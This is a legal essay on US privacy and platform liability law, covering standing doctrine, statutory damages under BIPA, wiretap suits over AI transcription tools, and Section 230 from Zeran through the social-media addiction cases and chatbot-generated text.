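Modern privacy cases start from the Supreme Court's decision in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They expected it to pick up their conversations with clients and sources, and were already spending money to keep those conversations confidential. The Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs could not create an injury by spending money to avoid harm that might never happen. Because the surveillance was secret, they could hardly have proved that anyone had listened to them, and the rule is hardest to meet when the defendant can conceal the injury in this way.

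*Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) concerned a people-search website whose profile of Thomas Robins wrongly described him as married, well off and holding a graduate degree. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law on the accuracy of consumer reports. The Act allows $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation without proof of loss, but the Court held that he still needed a concrete injury, not just a "bare procedural violation". An intangible harm could count if it closely resembled one that American or English courts had traditionally heard. Lower courts struggled to apply this. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) contrasts an appeals court ruling that found no concrete harm when a shop printed ten digits of a card number on a receipt with another that found harm when a shop printed 16.

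The Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) made the test stricter. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a Nissan because his credit report carried an alert. TransUnion, the credit agency, had matched his name to a Treasury list of terrorists and drug traffickers by comparing only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received letters like the one TransUnion sent him over a seven-month period. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit cut to about $40 million.

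The two sides agreed before trial that TransUnion had sent the reports of only 1,853 class members to potential creditors in those seven months. The justices held, by five votes to four, that these 1,853 had standing because a false suggestion of terrorism sent to a third party resembles defamation. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files but could not sue over it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared their situation to someone writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. He wrote that the risk of TransUnion sending the report later could justify an order to prevent it, but not damages.

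| | Reports sent to creditors | Reports not sent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,853 | 6,332 |
| Claim that TransUnion was careless about accuracy | Standing | No standing |
| Two claims about the format of its letters | Ramirez only | No standing |
| Share of the $40 million award, at an equal rate per person | About $9.1 million | About $31.2 million |

The split resulted partly from how the lawyers ran the case. They sought damages for a 46-month period, but the agreed figure for how many class members had reports sent out covered only seven months. They argued that TransUnion had probably sent out many more reports in the other 39, and a rough calculation supports them. If 22.6 percent of the class had a report sent out in any seven months, and everyone faced the same steady risk, the figure over 46 months would be about 81 percent. The true figure was probably lower, since some people apply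 for credit constantly and others almost never. Kavanaugh called the argument serious but pointed out that the lawyers could have asked for the class members' names and contacted them. The lawyers also argued, for the first time in the Supreme Court, that TransUnion had "published" the alerts to its own staff and its mailing contractors. The Court held that they had forfeited the point, and added that it would have failed anyway. The ruling establishes that 6,332 people did not prove that anyone saw their alerts, but some of those alerts may have been seen.

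### Is a privacy violation a harm?

Kavanaugh's defence of a strict rule is mainly about who should enforce the law. Without it, he argued, Congress could let a resident of Hawaii sue a factory for polluting land in Maine. Unlike private plaintiffs and their lawyers, government officials answer to the public for which violations they pursue.

Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, distinguished duties owed to the whole community from duties owed to a particular person. In his view, the Hawaiian would lose, but someone whose own credit file was wrong could sue without showing any further loss. He pointed out that the first Congress let copyright owners collect fixed sums without proving that an infringer had cost them money. Kavanaugh replied that Congress could get around this distinction by declaring that every American has an individual right to clean air. Justice Elena Kagan disputed the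 majority's view of the facts, asking why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one.

In *Privacy Harms* (2021), the law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove argue that much privacy litigation fails because its remedies don't fit the purpose of enforcing the law. If a suit exists to deter companies from breaking a rule, they say, how much each plaintiff suffered is often irrelevant. Where harm does matter, they count not only lost money and damaged reputations but also discrimination, the chilling of speech, and the damage to a relationship when someone breaks a confidence. They call the law's current treatment of privacy harms "a jumbled, incoherent mess", and the card-receipt rulings support that description. Their follow-up article, *Standing and Privacy Harms*, objects that the *TransUnion* majority turned people away although Congress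 had given them a right to sue and a jury had found the company at fault.

The main difficulty, raised in a review of their work on the legal site Jotwell, is that thousands of people suing over a single violation could cost a company far more than its offence deserves. In *TransUnion* itself, the desk-drawer comparison is weak because the company's business is sending out the files it keeps. The comparison is stronger for the claims about letters, because the plaintiffs had no evidence that anyone except Ramirez had even opened the envelopes.

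The ruling limits only federal courts. The Congressional Research Service notes that someone without standing under Article III may still be able to sue in state court. Whether she finds a lawyer depends largely on how much the claim is worth.

### What a fixed sum per person does

Statutory damages are amounts that a law sets in advance and a plaintiff can collect without proving what she lost. Suppose an AI company records 100,000 people's voices without their consent. One state's law awards each person $1,000, while another's requires each person to prove her loss, which is about $20. In both states the lawyers would spend $3 million, have a 30 percent chance of winning and keep a third of any award.

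| | Fixed sum of $1,000 | Proven loss of $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Award if the class wins | $100 million | $2 million |
| Average award, at a 30 percent chance | $30 million | $600,000 |
| Lawyers' average fee | $10 million | $200,000 |
| Cost of bringing the case | $3 million | $3 million |
| Lawyers' average gain or loss | $7 million gain | $2.8 million loss |

Lawyers would be unlikely to take the second case, although the company did exactly the same thing. They would break even only if each person had lost at least $300. Even then, the judge might refuse to certify a class because each member would have to prove a different loss, and few people would sue alone over $300. Courts in the second state would therefore be unlikely to consider whether recording the voices was wrong.

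A fixed sum can also keep a case from reaching judgment, as the copyright damages probably did in *Bartz*. The company in the first state could lose $100 million, so it has good reason to settle before a judge rules on the difficult questions.

### Illinois and its neighbours

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if it was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. She did not allege that anyone had misused it. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the violation alone was enough to make him "aggrieved". That rule is close to the one Justice Thomas wanted for federal courts.

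In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court held 4–3 that a company breaks the law every time it scans someone, so an employee who clocks in with a fingerprint gains a new claim at each shift. White Castle estimated it might owe more than $17 billion. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*, the company and its supporters had warned of "annihilative liability". The majority answered that the statute's words were clear and that the legislature could change them.

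In August 2024 the Illinois legislature amended the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) to limit each person to one recovery for each method of collection. The amendment did not mention pending lawsuits, but on 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it covers them. The court reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, not what the law forbids, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* reports that Reginald Clay said his employer had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times, which at $5,000 a scan came to $7.5 million. Under the amendment he can recover at most $5,000.

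Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reported that lawyers expect the decision to reduce settlements. But it came from a federal court and BIPA is a state law, so Illinois judges could still read the amendment differently. Large companies remain exposed either way. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reported that the Seventh Circuit had refused to hear Apple's appeal against the certification of a class. The $32.5 billion equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people.

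Texas has had a biometric law since 2009 but lets only its attorney general enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 a violation. No attorney general sued under it until 2022, when Texas accused Meta of scanning faces in Facebook photos without permission. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024, and Google settled a group of Texas privacy claims for nearly as much in 2025. State enforcement can therefore cost a company more than any private suit has. But Texas courts almost never had to interpret the law in its first 15 years, whereas Illinois courts had to decide who may sue, when a violation happens and how much it costs. Much of American case law on biometric data interprets the Illinois statute, in suits that mostly involve employers' time clocks and consumer apps.

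### Clearview AI

Clearview AI copied photographs of people from public websites, used AI to measure their faces, and sold a search engine that identifies a stranger from a picture. After *The New York Times* described the company in January 2020, people sued it in Illinois and New York.

Some of the plaintiffs did not want to be in federal court. One group of Illinois residents alleged only "bare statutory violations" of BIPA, and the Seventh Circuit agreed that they lacked federal standing and sent them back to state court, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI biometric data privacy suit sent back to state court*. This reversed the usual positions, since Clearview wanted a federal court to find a concrete injury that the plaintiffs insisted they had not alleged.

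Eleven other cases went to one federal judge in Chicago, Sharon Johnson Coleman, and together they were a strong test of whether face searching is lawful. The plaintiffs had experienced lawyers and a statute written for biometric data, and they added claims under the laws of California, New York and Virginia. In 2022 Coleman let most of the case proceed and rejected Clearview's argument that the First Amendment protected its searches. Her ruling, like the one in *Garcia*, did not bind any other court.

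The case against Clearview never reached trial because the company had too little money. The Seventh Circuit's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026) cites the mediator, a retired federal judge, who said that Clearview could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions of dollars". Plaintiffs who won at trial might have collected nothing from a bankrupt company. Their lawyers instead negotiated a payment equal to a 23 percent stake in Clearview, which the plaintiffs valued at $51.75 million in January 2024. If the database includes even a million people from Illinois, damages at BIPA's lowest rate of $1,000 each would total $1 billion, about 19 times the value of the stake.

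The deal did not restrict what Clearview does. State attorneys general objected that the settlement was unfair because it let the company keep using class members' faces (Bloomberg Law, *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States*, 2025). Clearview had already agreed, in a separate 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, to stop giving private businesses access except as BIPA allows.

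None of the eight people who originally represented the class accepted the deal. Their attorneys variously wanted an order against Clearview without damages, a fight that would bankrupt it, or a case against its customers, according to the lead lawyers. The lead lawyers found four new representatives who accepted it. Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025, and two class members appealed.

On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit cancelled the approval and sent the case back. Under the agreement, each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the money, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. Every representative who approved the agreement lived in one of those four states, so nobody had bargained for the people receiving one share. The judges thought the ranking was probably right, because BIPA gave Illinois residents the strongest claims,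 but they could not tell whether a ten-to-one ratio was fair.

The ruling is binding law on how to settle a class action. The judges saw no inherent problem with paying victims in equity or with leaving Clearview's business alone, and they described the claims from outside Illinois as "novel and untested". They also wrote that weighing the technology's dangers against its use in solving crimes is a job for legislatures. After six and a half years, no appeals court has decided whether a company may build a face-search engine from public photographs. BIPA cases against Facebook ($650 million), Google ($100 million), TikTok ($92 million) and Snap ($35 million) also ended in settlements.

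### Wiretap laws and AI tools

Most states have nothing like BIPA, so lawyers look for older statutes that provide fixed damages. Their favourite is the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, which legislators wrote with telephone taps and hidden recorders in mind. It forbids outsiders to listen in on a communication, or anyone to record a confidential one, without every participant's consent, and it allows plaintiffs to recover $5,000 per violation without proving a loss.

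A party to a conversation can't eavesdrop on it, so many of the suits over AI depend on whether the company that supplies a transcription tool is an outsider. Some federal judges in California treat the supplier like a tape recorder used by the business on the call. Others ask whether the supplier could use the conversation for its own purposes. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned Verizon, Hulu and GoDaddy complained that Google's AI had transcribed and analysed their calls. The judge refused to dismiss the case, holding that it was enough for Google to be capable of using the calls to improve its own models, whether or not it had done so. Another judge reached a similar result the same year for a woman who had phoned a Domino's restaurant and spoken to an AI ordering system run by another company.

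If Keller phoned her pharmacy about her medication and an AI tool transcribed the call, her case could depend on which judge heard it. The tape-recorder approach would probably end the case unless she could allege that the tool's supplier had used the recording. Under *Ambriz*, she could proceed by alleging only that the supplier was capable of using it. Neither test depends on how much the recording hurt her.

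In August 2025 a man who was not an Otter.ai customer sued the company, whose software joins online meetings and takes notes. He alleges that Otter.ai recorded him without his consent and used the recordings to train its AI. Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, claiming that outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

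In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), a woman sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law over software that had recorded her clicks and movements on a pet-supply website. The Ninth Circuit found that she lacked standing. It compared the software to a shop assistant watching customers to see which aisles were popular, which no court had traditionally treated as an injury. An intimate conversation with a chatbot is much closer to the private matters that older privacy law protected, so *Popa* need not defeat suits over captured chatbot conversations. But the plaintiffs' lawyers will have to say what the conversations contained, not only that a company captured them.

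The other decision came from Judge Vince Chhabria, who had ruled on fair use in *Kadrey* four months earlier. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center*, a woman alleged that a clinic's website had passed data about her visits to Meta. Chhabria granted summary judgment to the clinic because the California law covers reading a message while it is in transit, and the evidence showed that Meta had not done that. He called the statute's language "a total mess" and urged the legislature to rewrite it. Because the law also creates crimes, he read its unclear passages narrowly. A legislator drafting a rule for website tracking today would probably not make a patient's privacy depend on when Meta's computers read the data.

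New technology causes similar trouble under BIPA, though that law is much younger. BIPA exempts some data collected for health care, and an eyewear company argued that the exemption covered an online tool for trying on glasses. The trial judge dismissed the suit against the company, but the Seventh Circuit revived it because the judge lacked enough evidence on that point, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*. The same court upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung, rather than their own phones, had their data (Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*).

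## Section 230: how an early ruling set the law for platforms

Like California's wiretap law, Section 230 is older than most of the technology that judges now apply it to. Congress passed it in 1996, when online discussion mostly meant bulletin boards. The next year, a federal appeals court read it very broadly in a case it decided on the pleadings alone, and nearly every other court followed. Plaintiffs have since looked for claims that fall outside this reading.

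### A brokerage sues a bulletin board

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, wrote on its financial bulletin board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president had committed fraud in a share offering. Stratton sued Prodigy for libel. (The president and the firm's founder, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

Libel law treated a newspaper as a publisher, liable for what it printed as though it had written it. A bookshop was a distributor, liable only if it knew or should have known that it was selling a libel. In 1991 a federal judge treated CompuServe, an online service that did not review posts before they appeared, as a distributor. But in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the New York trial judge Stuart Ain held that its rival Prodigy was a publisher because it advertised itself as a family service, set rules for posts,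 and used software and discussion leaders to enforce them. Prodigy was therefore more exposed to liability for trying to remove offensive posts than if it had ignored them.

The ruling bound no other court. The two sides settled, and Prodigy asked Ain to withdraw his decision. Stratton did not object, but Ain refused, partly because such a new field needed precedents. By then two congressmen, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, had drafted what became Section 230.

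Under Section 230's main provision, no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law are among the exceptions. Congress did not mention distributors, so courts had to decide whether a service that knew about a libel and left it online could still be liable.

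### *Zeran v. America Online*

Kenneth Zeran brought the case that settled this question. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted a message on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board advertising T-shirts with slogans celebrating the attack. The message told buyers to call "Ken" and gave Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran had no part in it. Strangers began calling to abuse him, some with death threats, and he couldn't change the number because he ran his business from it. AOL told him it would remove the message, but more appeared. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. An Oklahoma City radio host then read the message on air and urged listeners to call.

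Zeran could not identify the person who had posted the messages, so he sued AOL for negligence. He accused the company of taking too long to remove them, refusing to post a retraction and failing to screen for new ones. He accepted that Section 230 stopped him from treating AOL as a publisher, but argued that AOL was still a distributor and had become liable once he told it about the messages.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, rejected this argument in November 1997. It reasoned that a distributor is a kind of publisher in libel law, because it also passes the statement on. It also thought that liability after notice would defeat the purpose of Section 230. A service would have to investigate every complaint quickly or delete the post, and anyone who disliked a post could get it removed by complaining.

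An invented example shows the strength of this argument and its drawback. Suppose a service receives 100 complaints about posts, and only one complaint is justified. The service earns $1 in advertising from each post, and investigating a complaint costs $200. If the law allowed a suit, ignoring the justified complaint would cost the service $10,000 in damages.

| Response to the 100 complaints | Cost if notice creates liability | Cost under *Zeran* |
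|---|---|---|
| Ignore them all | $10,000 | Nothing |
| Investigate each one | About $20,000 | About $20,000 |
| Delete every post | $100 | $100 |

With liability after notice, the service deletes 99 harmless posts, while under *Zeran* it ignores everyone who complains, including the person with a real grievance. In 1998 Congress chose a rule closer to liability after notice for copyright, giving services a safe harbour only if they remove infringing copies on request.

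Zeran had a sympathetic story but probably a weak libel claim. He lost a separate suit against the radio station because he could not show that the broadcast had damaged his reputation. The Fourth Circuit never had to consider such weaknesses in his suit against AOL because it held that Section 230 barred the claim. It described the protection in general terms, as covering a publisher's traditional decisions about whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content. Lawyers later relied on that phrase in disputes very different from libel.

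Zeran's choice of claim may also have mattered. AOL's staff had told him that the first message would come down, but the court treated his suit as a negligence claim and called it indistinguishable from an ordinary libel action. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman whose former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her said a Yahoo executive had personally promised to have them removed. The Ninth Circuit dismissed her negligence claim but let her sue over the broken promise, because a promise creates a duty that has nothing to do with publishing. Zeran might not have been able to prove a firm enough promise, and no court had yet said that proving one would help.

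### How the reading spread

The Supreme Court declined to hear Zeran's appeal. The Fourth Circuit's ruling bound only federal trial courts in five states, but over the next decade federal appeals courts and several state courts adopted it, sometimes reluctantly. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a federal judge in Washington ruled for AOL in a libel suit over a story by Matt Drudge, a gossip columnist AOL was paying $3,000 a month. The judge wrote that on a "clean slate" he would have agreed with the plaintiffs.

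The California Supreme Court was the most important state court to follow *Zeran*. Ilena Rosenthal, who ran a discussion group on women's health, had copied another person's article accusing a doctor of stalking to two newsgroups. She kept posting after she was warned that it was false. A state appeals court broke with *Zeran* and held that she could be liable as a distributor, but the California Supreme Court reversed in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006). The justices admitted that protecting people who deliberately spread libels has "disturbing implications". But they found the Fourth Circuit's reading of the statute sound, and said that any change to the "settled law" should come from Congress.

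The law was settled largely because courts agreed with one another, which can entrench an early mistake. But courts would likely also have agreed if the first one was right. Congress had some chance to object and did not, and a House committee report in 2002 endorsed the courts' approach. Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed in 2020, arguing that courts had read protections into Section 230 that its words don't contain. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), Ninth Circuit judges also described the law as extending the old protection for distributors to the internet. In his blog post *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, law professor Eric Goldman calls that idea "a bogus meme that will never die" and notes that the judges overlooked the word "speaker", which stands beside "publisher" in the statute.

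In *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels* (2010), David Ardia examined the 184 decisions that courts issued in Section 230's first thirteen years. Online services usually won, but more than a third of the claims survived a Section 230 defence. Courts took nearly a year on average to rule on the defence, so even companies that won typically paid nearly a year of legal bills. According to Ardia, judges also applied the law haphazardly.

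The count probably understates how much *Zeran* protected companies, because lawyers would have turned away people with complaints like Zeran's, and courts never ruled on their disputes. The one-third of claims that survived came disproportionately from people whose lawyers had seen a way around the ruling.

### New facts and new pleadings

The parents in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) found such a way. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour and hit a tree. Shortly before, one had opened Snapchat to use a filter that printed the user's speed on a photo. The parents of two of them alleged that users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew this and did too little about it.

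The trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit reversed. Under the Ninth Circuit's three-part test, which it set out again in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), Section 230 bars a claim if three conditions are met: the defendant is an online service, the plaintiff is trying to treat it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information at issue. The parents' claim met neither of the last two conditions. Any manufacturer has a duty to design a reasonably safe product, whether or not it publishes anything, and Snap itself had made the filter. The danger was the same whatever message the young men meant to send, and even if they sent none.

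The parents had unusually favorable facts. In most suits against platforms, the plaintiff has to argue that the harm came from how the platform presented another user's post. Two years before *Lemmon*, the Ninth Circuit rejected such a claim in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, where a man had died after buying drugs through a website that recommended discussion groups to him and emailed him when others replied. The judges treated the recommendations as tools for publishing what users wrote.

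In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, died in the Islamic State attacks in Paris in 2015. Her family sued Google under an anti-terrorism law, saying that YouTube's algorithms had promoted the group's videos. The Ninth Circuit had mostly ruled for Google under Section 230. Judge Marsha Berzon joined that ruling only because earlier decisions bound her, and she called for a narrower reading of Section 230.

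The justices did not decide how far Section 230 reaches. Twitter had asked them to hear a similar case, over an attack in Istanbul, if they took the Gonzalez case. In the Istanbul case they held unanimously that ordinary recommendations and a failure to remove the group's accounts did not amount to aiding the attack. The Gonzalez family's claim was much the same, so the justices sent it back in a three-page opinion, declining to apply Section 230 to a complaint that seemed to state "little, if any, plausible claim for relief". The Supreme Court had gone 27 years without ruling on the law's reach, and the plaintiffs in the case that finally raised the issue there would probably have lost even without Section 230.

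A better-matched claim reached the Third Circuit a year later. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after copying a "blackout challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had put in her feed. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the court revived most of her mother's suit, relying on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In *Moody*, a trade group for large platforms had opposed state limits on moderation by arguing that choosing and arranging posts for a feed is the platform's own expression. The Supreme Court had written that it is. The Third Circuit applied that view to the mother's suit, reasoning that if the feed is TikTok's own expression, TikTok is not being sued over information provided by somebody else.

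A serious weakness in that reasoning is that readers' letters remain the readers' own, even though a newspaper expresses itself by choosing which to print. The Fourth Circuit had treated this kind of choice as what Section 230 protects. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit also refused to adopt that reasoning. Jane Doe, a victim of sex trafficking, alleged that Instagram's algorithms had encouraged connections between traffickers and vulnerable users. The judges held that *Moody* had not overruled *Dyroff* and that Section 230 barred her trafficking claim, though they revived part of her suit under product liability law. Their opinion is unpublished and doesn't set precedent, but *Dyroff* remains precedent in the circuit. A parent in Philadelphia can therefore sue over some recommendations that a parent in San Francisco probably can't.

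### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiffs in the social media addiction suits combined the two lines of attack. They based their claims on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, rather than on any particular post. Daily Journal's *Beyond the warning label* describes this as a decision to attack the architecture instead of the content.

Judges have differed on which claims against platforms Section 230 bars. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl considered whether it barred the state suits and let negligence claims go ahead. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who manages the federal suits from Oakland, assessed the platforms' features one at a time. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds because they are a way of publishing. In Los Angeles, endless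 scrolling was part of the case that went to the jury.

The plaintiff in that case was KGM, the young woman who had settled with Snap and TikTok before the trial. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total is 70 percent ($4.2 million) and Google's is 30 percent ($1.8 million).

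Meta asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict, arguing that KGM had been addicted to other people's posts, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Kuhl refused on 9 June. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that she considered the companies' design choices to be outside Section 230 and had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. She found substantial evidence that YouTube's features would cause addiction "regardless of the particular content", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*.

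An appeals court may not fully accept Kuhl's position, because an endless feed would not be addictive without content. The position is stronger if it means that the same posts would have done KGM less harm in a feed that stopped. Experts can test that claim about design by keeping the posts the same and changing the features. *Lemmon* was an easier case because the speed filter was dangerous even without posts.

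Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The appeals go to a California state court, so they won't settle the question for the federal suits.

### Who can appeal, and when

Meta had been trying for much longer to get Section 230 before a federal appeals court. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that the law barred some claims but not others. Meta asked for permission to appeal the first of these rulings early, and she refused. It appealed the next ones without asking, relying on the collateral order doctrine. This narrow exception allows an immediate appeal of a ruling that settles an important question separate from the merits, if waiting until after judgment would be too late to protect the right at stake.

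Whether Meta could appeal before trial depended on what kind of protection Section 230 gives. A government official with immunity from suit has a right not to face trial, and loses it for good if a trial goes ahead by mistake. A defence to liability only protects the defendant from losing, so an appeal after the trial can correct a mistake. In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, published on 10 August 2026, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, and the court dismissed Meta's appeal.

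Meta's best evidence was another sentence in the statute: "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. If the second half already protects companies from liability, the first half should add something, such as protection from being sued. Nguyen answered that the first half might cover suits for court orders instead of damages, and that Congress sometimes repeats itself to be safe. She pointed to other laws in which Congress had explicitly granted immunity from suit. The Ninth Circuit had sometimes called Section 230 immunity from suit, but never in a case where it mattered whether the immunity was from suit or only from liability, so those descriptions did not bind her. Only the Tenth Circuit had decided the point before, in 2016, and it reached the same answer.

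She also relied on the drafting history. The House bill did not contain the disputed sentence. Negotiators added it among what they called "minor modifications", and she thought this an unlikely way to create a rare form of immunity. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) reports that Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of the law, objects that the negotiators added the sentence precisely to prevent litigation. His account makes Meta's reading more plausible, but the sentence mentions only state and local law, so even on that reading it would not obviously protect a company from federal claims.

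Mike Masnick, Techdirt's editor, argues that the ruling removes most of the law's value, which he sees as ending bad suits early. He quotes an earlier opinion in which the Ninth Circuit warned of websites facing "death by ten thousand duck-bites". In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) argues that Meta can afford years of litigation, but smaller services can't and will remove users' posts to avoid it.

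The plaintiffs had asked the court to dismiss the appeals as premature. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case alongside Tech Justice Law, explains why American courts prefer a single appeal at the end. A party that could appeal every ruling immediately could prolong a case indefinitely and make it far more expensive. This is a real concern for a family suing Meta, as it was for smokers suing R.J. Reynolds.

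The critics are right about small services but overstate the change. A judge can still dismiss a suit under Section 230 at the start, and the company then pays no more than before. The Ninth Circuit had never recognised a right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss the suit, and it had dismissed one such appeal in 2023, though without considering the collateral order doctrine. The ruling hurts a company when the judge wrongly refuses to dismiss and the company can't afford to continue to judgment. The company will then settle, and no higher court will correct the mistake.

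Appeals courts therefore hear more Section 230 cases that plaintiffs lost than cases that companies lost. *Zeran*, *Barrett*, *Barnes*, *Dyroff*, *Lemmon*, *Gonzalez* and *Anderson* all reached appeals courts after the plaintiff had lost, as Jane Doe's case did. When a company loses on Section 230, the case usually settles before the company can appeal.

Suppose judges accept the Section 230 defence in 50 suits and reject it in another 50, every loser appeals when allowed, and appeals courts reverse one ruling in five. Suppose also that, if companies can't appeal until final judgment, they settle 45 of the 50 suits in which judges rejected the defence before then, and lose and appeal the other five.

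| | Both sides can appeal at once | Companies must wait |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals reviewed | 50 | 50 |
| Refusals to dismiss reviewed | 50 | 5 |
| Appellate rulings for companies | 50 | 41 |
| Appellate rulings for plaintiffs | 50 | 14 |

The share of appellate rulings that favour companies rises from 50 to 75 percent, although trial judges favour them no more than before. Meta could therefore gain more favourable precedents under the rule it fought, while paying more in settlements. Counting rulings doesn't measure their importance, though, since *Lemmon* alone probably changed the law more than dozens of decisions that upheld dismissals.

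The rulings that companies do obtain will also come later, with more evidence before the court. Earlier courts had only the plaintiffs' allegations, but the judges in KGM's appeal will have five weeks of trial evidence about how the features work and a jury's finding that they harmed her.

Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, reported that the decision left about 2,400 federal suits to proceed, with the states' trial against Meta due to open eight days later. Meta settled that case on 26 August for about $17 billion, so Gonzalez Rogers's rulings on the states' claims will probably never reach a federal appeals court. The second Los Angeles test case also ended in settlements, first with Meta during jury selection and then with Snap, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. KGM's case is still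 the most likely to produce an appellate ruling on addictive design.

### Text that a chatbot writes

Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that somebody else provided, but a chatbot generates its own sentences. On the most natural reading, the company that built the chatbot is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating them. The Ninth Circuit repeated in August that online services can still be liable for "the creation of content". At the *Gonzalez* hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a program that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond choosing and arranging other people's material, and that Section 230 would not protect it. Cox and Wyden have both said they did not intend the law to cover generative AI.

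The contrary argument is that an AI company only processes information from others, because the user supplies the prompt and the model builds its reply from patterns in what other people wrote. Courts have accepted a modest version of this argument. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Texas man complained that Google's search results placed his name beside the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case listed next to his. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google, even though its software had automatically produced the misleading extract.

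That decision would bind a federal judge in Ohio who heard Keller's case, but it probably wouldn't protect the chatbot company, because Google had only shortened an existing page and added no words of its own. The claim that Ruth Keller no longer needed her medication originated with the chatbot. The company would have a better argument if the chatbot had quoted a website, or if the user had dictated the statement and asked only for better grammar. Courts may well treat these uses separately, as Gonzalez Rogers did with the features of Instagram.

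No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers text a chatbot writes, and defendants have given judges few chances to do so. When Character.AI asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*, it relied on the First Amendment and did not raise Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued over a false ChatGPT statement that he had been accused of embezzlement, and a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI under ordinary libel law. OpenAI did list Section 230 among its defences when it answered the Raine family's suit in November 2025.

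AI companies have reasons to use the Section 230 defence sparingly. To win with it, they would have to argue that a chatbot's words come from other people. But in the copyright suits they argue that their models turn what they learned into something new, and an author's lawyer could quote the Section 230 argument against them. The First Amendment defence creates a similar problem, as TikTok found in *Anderson*, because a company that calls the output its own expression can't easily call it someone else's information.

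The rule on appeals will affect how soon appeals courts decide whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's text. In California's federal courts, a dismissal based on Section 230 could reach the Ninth Circuit long before a ruling that the law doesn't apply. California's state appeals courts have more freedom to step in early, and they have jurisdiction over the 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI.

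## Whether later cases correct a skewed rule

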